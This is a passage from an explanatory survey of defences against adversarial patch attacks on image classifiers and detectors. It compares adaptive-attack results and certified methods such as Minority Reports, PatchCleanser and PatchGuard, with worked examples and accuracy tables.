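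For SAC and Jedi, these conclusions nearly reverse those of Kang et al. In their tests, SAC was second only to DIFFender and Jedi failed badly under LaVAN, whereas here SAC is easy to bypass and Jedi holds up fairly well. One study used classifiers and the other used detectors, and their attacks also differed. Whether a defence survives adaptive attacks clearly depends on who designed the attack.

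Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to the complexity of SAM, the segmentation network it uses, which makes it hard to optimise a patch through it. They attribute DIFFender's robustness to its randomness. Under both explanations, a successful patch may still exist but be hard to find. Their explanation for Jedi is stronger. A patch seems to need high entropy to work, so an attacker who lowers the entropy to avoid detection also weakens the attack.

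The benchmark also measures how well defences find patches separately from how well they protect the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best, even though its masks were only average in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic patches, which are hard to stop, contain about as much fine detail as noise-like ones. The two kinds differ in the overall statistics of their features, so a program trained on one may not recognise the other. Retraining three defences on the new collection raised average precision by about 15 points. For SAC, it rose from 4.2 to 71.3 on one patch design left out of the training data. Retraining therefore helps against unfamiliar patches, but an adaptive attack could still find weaknesses in the retrained defences.

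### Proofs from intervals

After defeating LGS and Hayes's defence, Chiang and colleagues built what they describe as the first certified defence against patches. It treats each pixel under the patch as an interval from 0 to 1, the full range of values an attacker could choose, and calculates the range of every later value in the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a pixel under the patch and b is a clean pixel with value 0.5, the result must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The picture is certified if, at every patch position, the lowest possible score for the correct label is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other label.

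These intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. With 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the best version labelled 47.8% of clean pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 30.3%. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### The covering argument

A simpler proof comes from hiding each place the patch could be in turn. The defender puts a grey square slightly larger than the patch on the picture, classifies the result, moves the square by one pixel, and repeats until it has been everywhere. At some position the square covers the whole patch, and the classifier's input is then identical to the clean picture with the same square on it. The attacker therefore can't influence that answer, but the defender still has to work out which answer it is.

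McCoyd and colleagues use this argument in Minority Reports. Against a 5 × 5 patch, they use a 7 × 7 square, which completely covers the patch at nine neighbouring positions. The square fits at 22 × 22 positions on a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit, so the classifier runs 484 times. In the basic version, each 3 × 3 block of answers counts as one vote for a label if all nine agree, and is ignored if they don't. If all the votes are for the same label, the program returns that label. If different labels receive votes, it raises an alarm.

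If the classifier classifies covered pictures well, the nine unaffected answers produce a vote for the correct label. If the attacker wins a vote for another label elsewhere, the disagreement triggers the alarm. A clean picture is certified if every block votes for its correct label, with no abstentions, because any patch would leave at least one of those votes unchanged.

The full version relaxes the unanimity rule by dropping the lowest of the nine confidence scores and comparing the average of the rest with a threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but certifies fewer pictures. On CIFAR-10, three settings gave clean and certified accuracies of 92.4% and 43.8%, 90.6% and 62.1%, and 78.8% and 77.6%. McCoyd and colleagues found that the defence was extremely ineffective unless the classifier had trained on covered pictures.

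An alarm leaves the picture without a label, so an attacker can still stop the system from answering. For a driverless car, that may be nearly as harmful as a wrong answer.

### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser always returns a label. It classifies the picture under each mask in a set that covers every possible patch position. If all the labels match, it returns that label. Otherwise, it keeps each mask that gave a minority label in place and classifies the picture again with every mask in the set added in turn. If all the labels from this second round match the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

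Consider a strip of six pixels from a picture of a dog, with a patch on pixels 3 and 4. The masks are two pixels wide and can go in five positions:

| First mask | Answer | Answers after adding each of the five masks | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels 1–2 | Fox | Fox, cat, dog, cat, fox | Discard "fox" |
| Pixels 2–3 | Cat | Not needed | Majority label |
| Pixels 3–4 | Dog | Dog, dog, dog, dog, dog | Return "dog" |
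| Pixels 4–5 | Cat | Not needed | Majority label |
| Pixels 5–6 | Cat | Not needed | Majority label |

The attacker changes three of the five first-round answers to "cat" and also produces a second wrong label, "fox". But "fox" can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the answer "dog".

*PatchCleanser* proves that the result is correct for every permitted patch if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Under that condition, the first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one. In the second round, at least one mask always contradicts a wrong dissenting label, as happened with "fox". If the majority label is wrong, the right label is among the dissenters and passes the second round, so the program returns it instead of falling back on the majority.

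Larger masks reduce the number of runs. If a mask moves s pixels at a time and the patch is p pixels wide, the mask width m has to be at least

m = p + s − 1

With s = 2, three masks are enough for the strip. They cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. But the first and last together hide all six pixels, so the classifier could meet the condition only by guessing. The same trade-off applies to photographs. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, the default set has 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, each four times the area of the patch.

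### Limiting what each feature can see

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits the patch's influence inside the network. A convolutional network computes features at many positions, and each feature depends on one region of the picture, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the usual input picture, so a small patch can affect most features. Patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture made the network wrong 99.9% of the time.

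PatchGuard uses networks whose features have small receptive fields. If the fields are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. With 17-pixel fields placed 8 pixels apart, a 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 features. A 224 × 224 picture has 26 × 26 = 676 features, so about 95% of them are out of the attacker's reach.

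To change the label with so few features, the attacker has to give them abnormally large values. PatchGuard looks for such values and removes them before adding up the evidence for each label. Smaller values may not be removed, but they have less effect on the total. For some pictures, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no patch succeeds, whether its values are large or small. But each feature covers only a small piece of the object, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

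### What the guarantee costs

The table compares clean accuracy with certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the proof holds. The patch covers about 2.4% of the picture on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The PatchGuard figures come from *PatchCleanser*.

| Defence | Guaranteed result | CIFAR-10, clean | Certified | ImageNet, clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | Correct label | 47.8% | 30.3% | – | – |
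| Minority Reports | Correct label or alarm | 90.6% | 62.1% | – | – |
| PatchGuard | Correct label | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Correct label | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

PatchCleanser's advantage comes partly from its classifier, a large vision transformer. Unlike PatchGuard, PatchCleanser can use any network, and it lowers the transformer's 84.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by only about one percentage point.

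The gap between 83.9% and 62.1% is a drawback, but certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas the adaptive tests give upper limits. A better attack could greatly reduce DiffPAD's 88.3% under LaVAN, as happened with LGS, but no attack can reduce PatchCleanser's 62.1% if the patch stays within the assumed size and shape. The guarantee applies to a labelled test set, and nobody can check the certification condition for a new photograph without knowing the correct label.

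Defenders have to set the largest patch size in advance, and the proof does not cover larger patches. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 66.4% for patches covering 1% of the picture, 59.0% for 3% and 46.1% for 8%. Overestimating the patch size hardly affects clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 pictures, it was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% and 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. With two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

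The other drawback is running time. PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times when all the answers agree, and each answer that differs from the majority can add 36 more runs, up to 1,296 in total. It took 0.67 seconds per picture on average at the default setting. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the certified defences did worse than the best uncertified ones. With one fixed patch per picture, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 69.2 with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. A defender who expects only fixed patches might reasonably choose NutNet. But a test with fixed patches doesn't measure the benefit of ObjectSeeker's guarantee, which matters only against attackers who adapt.

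### Combining inpainting with masks at every position

In a locate-and-fill defence, a fill made only from pixels outside the mask is safe if the mask covers the whole patch, but no theorem guarantees that a saliency map, an entropy threshold or a trained network will produce a mask that covers every patch an attacker could design. SAC's shape completion guarantees full coverage only if the network's first mask is accurate enough, and an attacker can try to make it inaccurate.

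Inpainting can still be part of a certified defence if the program fills the hole at every mask position instead of searching for the patch. The covering argument works as long as the same visible pixels and mask always produce the same fill, so a diffusion model would need to reuse the same random noise each time.

This combination has worked well in semantic segmentation. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* compared black and inpainted strips in a method that certifies individual pixels. If a pixel keeps its correct label in every copy, a patch can't change that label without causing a disagreement that reveals the attack. Inpainting roughly tripled the share of pixels with this guarantee. It multiplied the share by about 2.5 under a stricter guarantee, which requires the label to be correct and not just the attack to be detected.

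For classification, McCoyd and colleagues suggested that inpainting might improve Minority Reports, but they tested only grey squares. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 22 points below its clean accuracy, so it has room for improvement. Inpainting the masked areas could help where two blank masks confuse the classifier, but probably not where they hide the whole object. The gain is likely to be smaller than in segmentation, where the network has to label the hidden pixels.

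The choice of fill would also affect the running time. Hayes reported 15 milliseconds for a patch covering a tenth of the picture. At that speed, the 36 fills in the first round would take about half a second with Telea's method. RePaint needs 2,500 network runs per fill, so the same round would take 90,000 runs.
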